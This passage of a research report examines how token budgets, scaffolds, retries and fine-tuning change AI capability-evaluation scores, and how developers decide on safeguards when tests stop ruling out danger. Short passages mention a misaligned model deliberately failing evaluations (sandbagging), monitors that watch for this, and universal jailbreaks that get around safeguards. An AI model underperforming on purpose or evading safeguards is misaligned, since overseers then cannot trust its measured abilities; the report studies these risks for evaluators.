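| Time grows as tokens^0.7 | 1.7 million | 340 million |
| AISI's illustration | Millions | Billions |

The horizon results point the same way. Raising the token cap twentyfold lengthened the frontier horizon sevenfold. If human time grows as tokens to the power 0.7 to 1.0, that increase should cover tasks 8 to 20 times longer. If tokens instead grow as human time to that power, it should cover tasks 20 to 72 times longer. Sevenfold is just below the first range and far below the second. This is only weak evidence, because the models' ability also limits their horizons.

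Token use should also grow faster than human time for a mechanical reason. Until compaction starts, it grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, as in the file-server example. In AISI's set-up, compaction begins once the record passes 130,000 tokens. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, that happens after about 65 steps, when the agent has used about 4 million tokens in total. After that, total use grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps. If steps increase in proportion to human time, the exponent relating tokens to human time should start near 2 and fall towards 1 on long tasks.

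Knowing which variable AISI fitted wouldn't settle the matter, because an evaluator can't just invert an equation fitted to scattered data. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) used puzzles from a website that combines mathematics and programming, and found that GPT-5.4's token use grew as human solving time to the power 0.644, with an *R*² of 0.541. In ordinary least squares, the slope for predicting tokens from time multiplied by the slope for predicting time from tokens equals *R*², so predicting time from tokens would give an exponent of 0.541/0.644, or 0.84. Inverting that equation makes tokens grow as time to the power 1.19. Depending on which variable is fitted, the same data imply that an hour-long puzzle needs either 14 or 131 times as many tokens as a one-minute puzzle.

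It is safer to base a cap on measured token use for the longest available tasks than on either exponent. The Last Ones, which represents about 20 hours of human work, needed at least 30 million tokens. On MirrorCode, a model used up to 1 billion tokens on a program that would take an engineer weeks. The best models can now finish some tasks that take a person a working week, so even a 50-million-token cap may stop runs that would have succeeded.

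### The case for keeping a low cap

AISI still compares models at 2.5 million tokens, which seems to work for ranking them. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* matches models that anyone can download to closed models of similar ability. At the low cap, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro about as well as one released five months earlier. Each matched the same closed models when AISI used 50 million tokens and a larger set of tasks. Jorgensen and colleagues found that 20 runs cut off at 1 million tokens were enough to tell successive generations apart, although it remained hard to predict which new tasks a new model would solve. Sometimes the low cap ranks models better. On AISI's six longest tasks, it separated Mythos Preview from GPT-5.5, while the two models tied without it.

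A score measured under a low token cap is still not a good estimate of what a model can do. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million. Two evaluators using different token budgets could therefore agree on which model is stronger but disagree about whether it is dangerous.

Few attackers would have to stop at 2.5 million tokens for lack of money. At the prices AISI reports, a run of 100 million tokens costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so a run of 2.5 million would cost about $2 with Opus and 3 cents with DeepSeek. This weakens another defence of low caps, that they show what people with little money could do, though McFadyen and colleagues agree that the low end of the curve is informative about misuse by such people.

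Cheap tokens don't make a weak model strong. DeepSeek V4-Pro didn't get as far through The Last Ones as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months earlier, even though both had a limit of 100 million tokens. But a strong model can be cheap to run. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest successful attack on Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated network, cost an estimated $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). An attack on a real company could cost much more, because AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no defenders were watching the network, and a set-up error gave the model a head start.

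The cap matters much more to the evaluator's budget than to an attacker's. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, the average run cost around $10, so five runs at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550 for every model tested, while an attacker pays only for the attack they want. Irregular proposes measuring cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes, which suggests a less arbitrary cap for modelling an attacker with little money. Cost per success is high when the token budget is very small, because almost nothing succeeds, and rises again when the budget is very large, because hopeless runs go on for too long. An attacker with little money would choose the token budget in between that makes each success cheapest. AISI and Irregular both found such a low point on their harder tasks.

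A well-funded attacker has no reason to stop at the cheapest point if more spending still brings more success. For that case, METR (2026) argues that a score at any fixed level of spending is unsatisfactory, and that it can be more useful to report how much success each further increase in spending adds. If success rises in a straight line with the logarithm of spending, this can be reported as points gained per tenfold increase in spending. If the returns follow a power law, it can be reported as the percentage gain in success from each extra 1% of spending. Unlike any fixed cap, either figure also helps account for falling token prices, which let the same attacker afford to move further along the curve even if the model never changes.

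## Tools, retries and training that raise a model's measured ability

Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of SWE-bench Verified tasks with light elicitation and 62.2% with heavy elicitation, according to figures from Pimpale and colleagues that Starace (2026) cites in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*. Besides giving a model a larger token budget, an evaluator can raise its score by changing the scaffold, letting it correct its answers, running it several times or training it further.

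### The gap in units of training compute

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) tried to measure such improvements on one scale by asking how many times as much training computation a developer would need to get the same result without them. If a model trained with computation *C* scores 60% with an improved set-up, and a model without that set-up needs computation *C*′ to reach 60%, the compute-equivalent gain is *C*′/*C*.

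In one example from the survey, a model with 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) wrote 100 solutions to each math word problem, and a version trained to judge solutions picked the best. This method outperformed a model with 175 billion parameters that had taken about 26 times as much computation to train, so the gain was equivalent to multiplying training computation by more than 26. Training the judge took about 0.05% as much computation as the original training, but producing each answer took about 200 times as much as before. Most of the methods in the survey had a gain equivalent to more than 5 times the training computation.

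Davidson and colleagues took their figures from papers by other researchers, who had reason to choose tests that suited their methods. A gain can also look large because extra training does little to raise scores on a particular test. The measure often doesn't work for agents, because no amount of training lets a model without tools run a program. The later studies below report gains in percentage points instead.

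### Scaffolds

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that for the best models on long tasks, the scaffold often affects the score more than the choice of model. On SWE-Bench Pro, six leading models scored within 4.9 points of each other in a standard scaffold. Moving Claude Opus 4.5 from that scaffold to Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent, raised its score from 45.9% to 55.4%. On a small version of SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in a scaffold built for software repair and 34% in a general-purpose one. That gap is probably better evidence of how much ability a badly suited scaffold can hide than of how much a very good one can add.

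METR (2026) found no statistically significant difference in time horizon between commercial coding agents and its own simpler scaffolds. Claude Code gave Opus 4.5 a longer time horizon than METR's scaffold did in 50.7% of bootstrap samples. Codex, OpenAI's equivalent, gave GPT-5 a longer one in only 14.5%. Raising Claude Code's budget from 8 million to 32 million tokens barely changed its result.

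One likely reason is that people usually check in on Claude Code and Codex while the agents work, whereas METR's tasks offer no human help. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help, although no user was there to reply. However, METR's time-horizon estimates are imprecise enough to miss a moderate gain, and its researcher thought small changes to the commercial agents might produce one.

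Scores also vary between identical runs, so a comparison of scaffolds has to account for chance. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three scaffolds and then reran them unchanged. Switching scaffolds changed about as many task results as rerunning the same setup. Where the data could put an upper limit on the difference in scores between scaffolds, that limit was 2 to 5 points. But OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, was 8 to 9 points behind with one model and 14 points ahead with another.

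*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a corrected version of the repair benchmark, reports a similar test in which switching among three scaffolds moved the scores of two models by less than 2 points and that of a third, Inkling, by 7.5. The first two models already scored above 95%, so a better scaffold could add little. On the 51 hardest tasks, Inkling solved 21 in its worst scaffold and 32 in its best, a difference of 22 percentage points. Outside coding, *BankerToolBench* (2026) found that the scaffold had a modest effect on the quality of investment-banking work and a much larger one on how long it took.

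Starace's own experiment produced one of the largest gaps. It used GAIA, a set of general-assistant tasks that involve browsing the web and reading files. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% in a simple loop of reasoning and acting, and 84% in a scaffold where one copy of the model plans, another acts and a third reviews the work. These figures leave out runs affected by a software fault. Counting those runs as failures halves the gap to 14 points.

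The simple loop also had a different web tool and no text editor. Another scaffold had the same tools as the planner-and-reviewer scaffold but no reviewer, and it gave Opus nearly the same estimated advantage. Tools may therefore explain much of the 28 points.

On coding tasks, a sound general scaffold seems to get most of the performance from a strong model that a commercial scaffold would. For Claude and Gemini models, *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that developers' own scores are only 2–4% above the best open-source results. But an evaluator can't know in advance whether a new model will be one of the exceptions. Starace suggests that running even one alternative scaffold would help show whether a score depends heavily on the first.

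### Second answers and second attempts

In AISI's June 2026 study, McFadyen and colleagues let models submit up to 999 answers in a single run. In half the runs, the model got feedback on whether each answer was right. In the other half, it got only confirmation that the scaffold had saved the answer. The team also compared one long run with ten shorter runs that had the same total token budget, counting a task as solved if any of the ten solved it. The table gives the average gains in percentage points.

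| Benchmark | Resubmitting, no feedback | Resubmitting, with feedback | Ten runs instead of one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 | 25.2 | 18.9 |
| HealthBench | 12.7 | 15.7 | 28.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 | 16.0 | 2.8 |
| TerminalBench | 8.4 | 12.4 | 6.3 |
| FrontierMath | 5.3 | 7.5 | 2.8 |

Models did better on every benchmark when they could resubmit answers. Telling them whether an answer was right significantly raised eventual success only on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro. On the exam, models kept gaining for 12 or 13 submissions, mostly by trying many short answers. Those gains partly measure how well a model can guess when its answers are checked against a key, which somebody asking a new scientific question doesn't have. Feedback is more realistic in hacking, where an attacker can see whether an exploit worked.

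Even the gains without feedback hold in practice only if someone can pick out the right answer, because a run counted as a success if any of its submissions was correct. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks, with the largest drop on HealthBench, where models reached a good answer and then made it worse.

Parallel runs helped most on Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench, whose questions are self-contained. A model can answer such a question with few tokens, so a tenth of the budget is still enough for a full attempt. Ten runs overtook a single run with the same total budget at about 23,000 tokens on HealthBench and about 219,000 on Humanity's Last Exam. Software tasks take much longer, and the model has to read and understand the same files again in every run before it makes any progress. On SWE-Bench Pro, ten runs overtook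 one only at 23 to 30 million tokens.

Starting over also lets a model drop a wrong idea. On the exam and HealthBench, most unsuccessful runs ended well before the model had used up its tokens, because it kept repeating an answer. The ten runs therefore probably used more of the shared budget than the single run did, so the comparison favors them more than it appears to.

Extra attempts also give the grader more chances to pass a wrong answer. On the exam this hardly matters, because the grader had passed only one of 2,186 wrong answers when checked against stronger graders. On HealthBench, 17% of the checked answers got scores that were too high by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and about as many got scores that were too low. Such errors cancel out in an average, as McFadyen and colleagues argue, but keeping the best of ten scores favours the errors that are too high, so the gain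 of 28.3 points is probably inflated.

### What ten attempts are worth

As in the file-server example, the chance of at least one success in *k* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, where *p* is the chance of success on each attempt. With *p* = 5% and *k* = 10, this is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A model that looks almost useless in a single attempt would succeed that often for someone willing to try ten times and able to recognise a success.

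The formula can badly overstate the gain when 5% is an average over many tasks. Suppose the model has a 10% chance on half of the tasks and no chance on the rest. With ten attempts at each task, it would solve 65% of the first half, or 33% of all tasks. If it instead always solves one task in twenty and never solves the others, it still solves only 5% with ten attempts.

Attempts at a single task can also fail together, because every copy of the model has the same gaps in its knowledge and tends to make the same mistakes. Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's repeated runs of a task usually all have the same result. Running the ten attempts is therefore safer than calculating what they would have achieved.

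### Training on the task domain

Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on a narrower set of data, can produce very large gains in one field. One model in Davidson and colleagues' survey was fine-tuned on carefully cleaned scientific and mathematical text, using about 10% as much compute as its original training. With 8 billion parameters, it beat a 540-billion-parameter model on a set of hard mathematics problems, a compute-equivalent gain of more than 67. On easier school mathematics, the gain was below 9.

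These results come from models far weaker than today's and concern mathematics, not weapons or hacking. None of the newer scaffold comparisons above involved fine-tuning a model for the tasks. Without measuring it, METR's researcher thought it plausible that GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 made for coding, would do much better in Codex than GPT-5 did, but doubted that it would more than double the horizon.

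The missing evidence matters most for models whose weights anyone can download, because an attacker can fine-tune them without the developer's permission. OpenAI's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, includes fine-tuning as a step for models whose weights OpenAI will release. It also calls for the best available scaffolds and a version of the model that almost never refuses. Even then, it treats a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model can do.

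Elicitation may also fail because a model underperforms on purpose, which METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says its automated monitors look for.

### What developers disclose

In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI, tabulated what seven developers had disclosed about elicitation. Anthropic and OpenAI described giving models tools and repeated attempts, and testing versions without the usual safety training, but neither mentioned fine-tuning for the domain under test. The table records no elicitation details for Google DeepMind or Meta, and no tests at all for DeepSeek, xAI or Zhipu AI.

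By November, the institute's table of eight developers was fuller. For cyber tests, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all described the tools or the scaffold. Google DeepMind had tested automated AI research using one of METR's scaffolds with few changes. For biological tests, Anthropic gave the most detail, including its tools, its scaffold and its use of a model that doesn't refuse. OpenAI's entry mentions only that it set the model to give its longest answers, and Google DeepMind's and xAI's entries list no elicitation. DeepSeek, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) and Alibaba disclosed nothing about either kind of test, though any of the eight developers may do more than it publishes.

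A model's score depends on how many attempts it gets. In the system cards behind the July table, Anthropic reported how often models solved its hacking tasks at least once in 30 attempts, while OpenAI used 12 attempts. A model with an independent 5% chance of success on each attempt would score 79% by Anthropic's measure and 46% by OpenAI's.

System cards also vary in how much they disclose about testing on ordinary benchmarks. For Humanity's Last Exam, McFadyen and colleagues found that the system card for the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking gave its token limits, a cap of 120 steps and the number of runs. From the GPT-5 system card, they could record only that the model submitted one answer. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a statement about a model's ability that doesn't specify how the ability was elicited is "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

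### Whether a method suits the next model

Some methods help less as models improve. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models gained less from parallel runs on all five benchmarks, although they compared only six models. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short runs than with one long run. An evaluator who kept splitting the budget across ten runs because that had helped older models would have understated what these three could do.

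Davidson and colleagues noted in 2023 that methods such as prompting a model to reason step by step often helped larger models more than smaller ones.

Whether the choice of scaffold matters less for stronger models, as Starace had predicted, seems to depend on how hard the tasks are. On GAIA's easier questions it did matter less. The gap between the best and worst scaffolds was 25 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 13 for Sonnet 4.6 and 3 for Opus 4.7. On the harder questions, the gaps for the same models were 26, 22 and 28 points.

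*Beyond the Model* (2026) compared a minimal scaffold with an elaborate one, using five models from each of two open-weight families. According to the summary in *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026), more capable models gained less from the elaborate scaffold on software repairs but more on open-ended work. Dangerous-capability evaluations depend most on tasks that are hard even for the newest model, so evaluators shouldn't count on scaffolds mattering less over time.

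A scaffold can also hide part of an improvement. In *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026), a set of research tasks, Opus 4.7 scored 68.3% in a minimal scaffold and 62.2% in Claude Code. Its gain over a weaker model was 11.5% in the minimal scaffold but only 6.1% in Claude Code. If those gains are in percentage points, the weaker model scored about 57% in the minimal scaffold and 56% in Claude Code, so testing it would have given almost no indication of which scaffold would suit Opus 4.7.

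A scaffold built for an older model sometimes works well with a newer one. METR built its Triframe scaffold for OpenAI's o1-preview in 2024, and preliminary results suggest that it still suits GPT-5 better than a simple loop does, though Opus 4.5 does better with the simple loop. Using newer scaffolds with older models is harder. When METR (2026) moved to version 1.1 of its suite, it left out some old models partly because they needed significant changes to the scaffold.

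An evaluator who tests a new model with last year's set-up may underestimate the jump in capability, while one who tests it with an improved set-up may credit the model with gains that came from better elicitation. Running the old and new models in both set-ups separates the two effects but takes four sets of runs instead of two.

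## What developers do when a test no longer rules out danger

Better elicitation makes a model's failure on a test stronger evidence that it lacks a capability, but it also makes failures rarer. With good tools, enough tokens and several attempts, a model may pass every test its developer has for a dangerous capability. The developer can then no longer use those tests to argue that the model lacks it. Passing doesn't prove that the model has the capability either, because the tests are usually easier than the real-world tasks they stand in for. The developer still has to decide whether to release the model, and with which safeguards.

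### What a failed test supports

Developers rule out a capability by testing an easier version of it. If a model can't break into a simulated network of two machines, it almost certainly can't break into a bank. But a model that gets into the simulation may still fail at the bank, where the network is larger, nobody has planted a flaw and defenders are watching.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model could attack a bank and a 40% chance that it will pass the simulation, and that any model able to attack the bank would pass. A failure would lower the 10% to zero, and a pass would raise it to 0.10/0.40, or 25%. If recent models have all passed, however, the developer might expect a pass with 98% probability. A pass would then raise the 10% only to 10.2%, so it would be almost no evidence of danger, but it wouldn't rule the danger out either.

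The chance falls to zero only if a capable model would always pass. If poor elicitation would make one in five capable models fail, a failure in the first example still leaves a 3% chance that the model could attack the bank. That may be too high if the harm would be catastrophic.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that evaluators can never be sure their elicitation was good enough. In one test of hacking ability, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of buffer overflows, the kind of flaw in the file-server example. With a new scaffold, the same model exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% with several. Using the first result to rule out the ability would have been a mistake. They conclude that evaluations can set a lower bound on what a model can do, but not an upper bound.

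Strictly speaking, failing a test never proves that a model lacks an ability, but some failures are much better evidence than others. GPT-4 Turbo's failure is weaker evidence because the scaffold suited it badly. A model that fails far easier tasks in several good scaffolds is less likely to have an ability that the tests missed. Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluators could in principle assess misuse of an existing model if they are better than any attacker at getting it to perform. Evaluators can probably outdo an amateur, but perhaps not a government with its own specialists. If the model's weights leak, attackers have much the same access to it as the evaluators.

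The argument is weaker still for a misaligned model, one with goals its developer didn't intend. Such a model might act on its own, using abilities that no evaluator brought out, or it might have failed the test on purpose. Even if evaluators are better than attackers at bringing out the model's abilities, the model itself may be better than the evaluators at using them.

Evaluators also have to test for the right dangers, and they won't have written tests for threats nobody has thought of. Barnett and Thiergart suggest, for example, that a language model trained partly on genetic data might spot biological threats that specialists have missed.

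### The safety margins of the early frameworks

A test result also has to remain valid until the next test. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, therefore set a safety margin in effective compute, which combines the computation used in training with improvements in how efficiently developers use it. Anthropic planned to retest after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and to design its tests to give a warning at least a sixfold increase before a model became dangerous. A model that reached the warning level just after one test would have at most four times that effective compute at the next, leaving a margin of 1.5 times before it became dangerous. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from 2024, aimed for a test after every sixfold increase. Both companies also planned to test about every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning.

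These margins work only if warning signs appear well before the danger does. Barnett and Thiergart point out that the gap might be smaller than developers expect, or that a single improvement might produce the warning sign and the dangerous capability together. Most of the elicitation methods that Davidson and colleagues surveyed improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training computation would, so one new method could use up most of a sixfold margin without any further growth in training.

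A later version of Anthropic's policy relied on the margin only implicitly, according to Barnett and Thiergart. In 2026 Anthropic began publishing Risk Reports, which cover its models over a stated period. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists changes to the coverage dates and new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. How much models improve between reports depends on the pace of progress, which Anthropic now tries to measure directly.

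The margins also assumed that current models would still fail the warning tests. By early 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 was passing most of Anthropic's.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and the survey of sixteen staff

Anthropic's policy sorted protections into AI Safety Levels, each stricter than the last. For AI research, one marker of level 4 was the ability to do the whole job of a junior, remote Anthropic researcher. Anthropic had used automated tests to rule this out for earlier models, but Opus 4.6 reached the top of those tests when it came out in February. Anthropic therefore surveyed 16 of its staff about whether the model had this ability, and reportedly none thought it did.

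METR (2026) reviewed this part of Anthropic's February Risk Report and found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. It criticised the survey's small sample, wording and coarse answer options, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no.

The miscount matters less than the other problems. If the 16 were a random sample of staff and all of them said no, as many as 17% of all staff could still have said yes if asked, at 95% confidence. With 15 answers, the limit is 18%. A larger survey would narrow that range, but it would still measure opinion. If researchers at Anthropic tend to underestimate the model in the same way, surveying a hundred of them could produce the same error.

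The question may also have been too narrow. A model could greatly speed up research without being able to replace a junior researcher, and METR thought Anthropic's argument overlooked this.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had only Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because of evidence that had appeared since the release, including its own evaluations and the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated research in any important field. That is reasonable evidence about Opus 4.6, but it comes too late for a developer deciding whether to release a model. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, written after Anthropic changed its report, drops the complaint about how Anthropic presented its evidence but still calls for a larger and more finely graded survey.

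Opus 4.6 solved nearly all the hacking problems in Cybench when given 30 attempts at each. It solved 66% of the tasks in CyberGym, another hacking benchmark, with one attempt at each. The newsletter *The Memo* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that the model had "saturated all of our current cyber evaluations" and had shown abilities beyond what those evaluations measure.

Those two scores don't show saturation in the strict sense. An unreliable model can score high if it gets thirty attempts, so the Cybench result doesn't show how often a single attempt would succeed. A score of 66% on CyberGym leaves plenty of room for improvement. Anthropic seems to have meant that the tests no longer helped it track progress, which can happen well before every score is near the maximum. Its policy had no formal threshold for cyber capability, so no particular safeguard was triggered when the tests stopped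 being useful.

In biology, Anthropic was already relying partly on safeguards. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, found the biology results "a bit suspicious" and noted that Opus 4.6 knew more than Opus 4.5. His *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026) also reports that Anthropic kept its level 3 protections in place. Anthropic's February Risk Report covers evidence about universal jailbreaks (prompts that reliably get around a model's safeguards) and how to fix them. Such evidence helps in judging whether an attacker could get at the model's knowledge. It can support a claim of low risk even when the model has that knowledge, but only while the safeguards hold.

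### Treating a model as dangerous without proof

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in the same month as Opus 4.6. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, a level for models that could, for example, automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. The model did well on OpenAI's cyber tests, but OpenAI considered strong results necessary for the High level, not sufficient. In the system card, OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level but could not rule it out, and it applied the safeguards anyway.

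In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its level 3 protections because the company could no longer clearly rule out that the model could help someone make a weapon. Two months later, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology, also without definitive evidence. Google DeepMind's framework sets an alert threshold below each critical capability level. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks in 2025, but Google DeepMind judged that it had not reached the critical level.

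Suppose misuse of a model would do a hundred times as much damage as the safeguards cost, and the safeguards would prevent 80% of that damage. Precaution is then justified if the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 1/(0.8 × 100), or 1.25%. No test that a model has passed could bring the chance that low. Waiting for proof of danger would also mean waiting for a demonstration of serious harm, or something close to it. In a related point, Barnett and Thiergart describe evaluations as showing the latest point at which somebody must act.

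The drawback of precaution is that it replaces measurement with a company's judgement, which outsiders can't easily check. OpenAI and Anthropic faced similar problems in February 2026. OpenAI couldn't rule out that GPT-5.3-Codex had a dangerous cyber capability, so it treated the model as having it. Anthropic's tests couldn't rule out that Opus 4.6 could automate junior research work, but the company treated the model as lacking that capability, based on a survey. Both decisions may have been right, since the capabilities and the costs of the safeguards differ. But the test results don't explain why only OpenAI assumed its model was dangerous.

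Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was right to release Opus 4.6 without level 4 protections, but described the company's reliance on overall impressions as "vibes". In the second part of the review, Mowshowitz wrote that the process was breaking down and was not on track to reliably give the right answer for Opus 5.

Applying safeguards as a precaution seems sound when they already exist and are easy to adopt. Precaution helps less once the developer has applied them, because every later model gets the same classification and the developer still needs to know whether one of them has reached the next level. If that level requires much stronger security or a halt to training, unnecessary precautions become more burdensome, and the developer is more tempted to look for a reassuring argument.

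### Measuring how much a model helps people

Developers can also measure danger by giving people a model and seeing how much better they do with it. In a typical trial, one group plans a difficult laboratory procedure using the internet, and another uses the internet and the model. Experts then score the plans without knowing which group wrote them. If the first group averages 25% and the second 60%, the uplift is the ratio of the two, or 2.4.

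This tests something closer to the real danger than a multiple-choice exam does, because it includes the trouble people have asking good questions and spotting wrong answers. But the scoring can still cap the measured uplift. If the unaided group scores 25%, even a perfect model can't raise the score more than fourfold, so a policy that requires safeguards at a fivefold uplift would never apply them. If the unaided group scores 1%, the ratio of aided to unaided scores is very unstable, because a few lucky points could double it.

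Trials of this kind can take months. If the best models' time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, as it does on METR's newest suite, it roughly triples during a six-month trial. The results would describe a model well behind the newest one. A finding of large uplift would still be useful, though, because newer models are unlikely to help less.

To estimate how much a model speeds up AI research, companies often ask employees how much faster they work instead of running a controlled trial. One Anthropic researcher put the gain from Opus 4.6 at 700%, *The Memo* reports. After employees reported a fourfold productivity gain from Mythos, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets the claim, on one simple reading, to mean that the company gets as much from AI as it would if its technical staff did everything four times faster, including meetings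 and thinking. Redwood Research thought a gain of that kind very unlikely. Employees may well be right that they write code four times faster and still finish projects only a little sooner, because they spend much of their time on other things or waiting for experiments.

### Anthropic's threshold of doubled progress

Anthropic's current policy sets a threshold based on the pace of progress rather than on whether a model can replace a researcher. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the threshold's two conditions. The first is that Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to be improving twice as fast as their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. The second is that the increase could plausibly come from AI automating the research rather than from faster growth in computation or other inputs.

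A threshold like this isn't limited by the length of the longest task in a test, and a company can see the pace rise before AI can do the whole job. METR had criticised the February report for missing that possibility. The concern behind the threshold is that AI could speed up AI research and so produce still better AI, leaving less and less time to check each new model.

In its August report, Anthropic said that the pace had not yet doubled. It also said it was "less confident in this assessment" than before, according to the technology news site SiliconANGLE. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be above two, though Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR, which read the private version, calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one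 of the company's indicators. A reader who saw only "not yet by a factor of 2" could easily have imagined a much lower figure.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, using the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. It held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training computation, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment from Anthropic but used free tokens, mostly for data analysis. It did not request or receive access to the unreleased models.

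Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said a rate nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have been surprising.

The public part of the evidence comes mostly from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR fitted one slope to the scores before October 2025 and another to those after. The later slope was 1.9 times as steep, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers the uncertainty in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include.

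The choice of breakpoint can greatly change the measured acceleration. Anthropic had already tried more than one by April, when it released Mythos Preview to selected users. With the break at Opus 4.5, the index rose by 15.5 points a year before the break and 28.8 after it, or 1.86 times as fast. With the break at Opus 4.6, the rates were 15.7 and 67.4, or about 4.3 times as fast. Mythos Preview came only two months after Opus 4.6, so one strong model had a large effect on the second ratio.

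METR's access to scores from unreleased models helped with this problem. Mowshowitz (2026) acknowledges in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, from public models alone, one could argue that progress had jumped once at Mythos and otherwise kept its old pace. The newer internal models made a lasting change in the trend look more likely than a single jump. They also raised the estimate of the acceleration, which had been 1.5 times or more in Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.5, published about six weeks before Mowshowitz wrote, and about 1.7 times in the card for a Haiku model.

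An index built from benchmarks has the same limits they do. When the strongest models pass most of the tasks, the point gap between two models depends on how hard the remaining tasks are, and METR had to assume how difficulty is distributed. Other assumptions gave accelerations from 1.1 times, which is hardly any, to 2.9 times, and METR said most of them fitted the data about equally well.

Including models from all developers brought the estimate down to 1.4. METR suggested that the difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the rise that followed, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Anthropic also had a relatively slow period before late 2025, which would make a return to normal look like acceleration.

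METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training computation as the cause of the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it by October 2026, but that other factors had played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff did not agree on AI's share.

### Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the models Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed that these models posed low catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment and read only the public, redacted version, concludes that Anthropic appears to have crossed the threshold already. Anthropic was more cautious in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public in the United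 States, and wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

"Plausible" seems the better word for the public evidence. METR compared recent progress with the average rate since March 2024, while the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. If the slow period pulled the average down, the ratio under the policy's definition is lower. The figure also falls if only AI's contribution counts. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.7 times. That may still be enough, because the policy, as Cotra describes it, only requires that the doubling be plausibly attributable to AI. The redacted evidence could also support a higher figure, and METR's overall judgement of about two included that evidence.

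Cotra then calculates how much AI would have to speed up researchers to double overall progress. Progress comes from more training computation and from better methods. Suppose each supplied half of the old pace. If the old pace is 1, the doubled pace is 2. Computation that keeps growing as before still contributes 0.5, so better methods must contribute 1.5, three times as much as before. If methods had supplied two-thirds of the old pace, they would need to improve 2.5 times as fast. Allowing for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it, Cotra uses a range of two to three.

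Researchers also need computation for experiments. Cotra assumes labour and experiments matter equally, so the rate at which researchers find better methods is proportional to the square root of labour times the square root of experimental computation. If computation stays fixed, doubling that rate takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times. New ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which brings Cotra's rough estimate to ten times.

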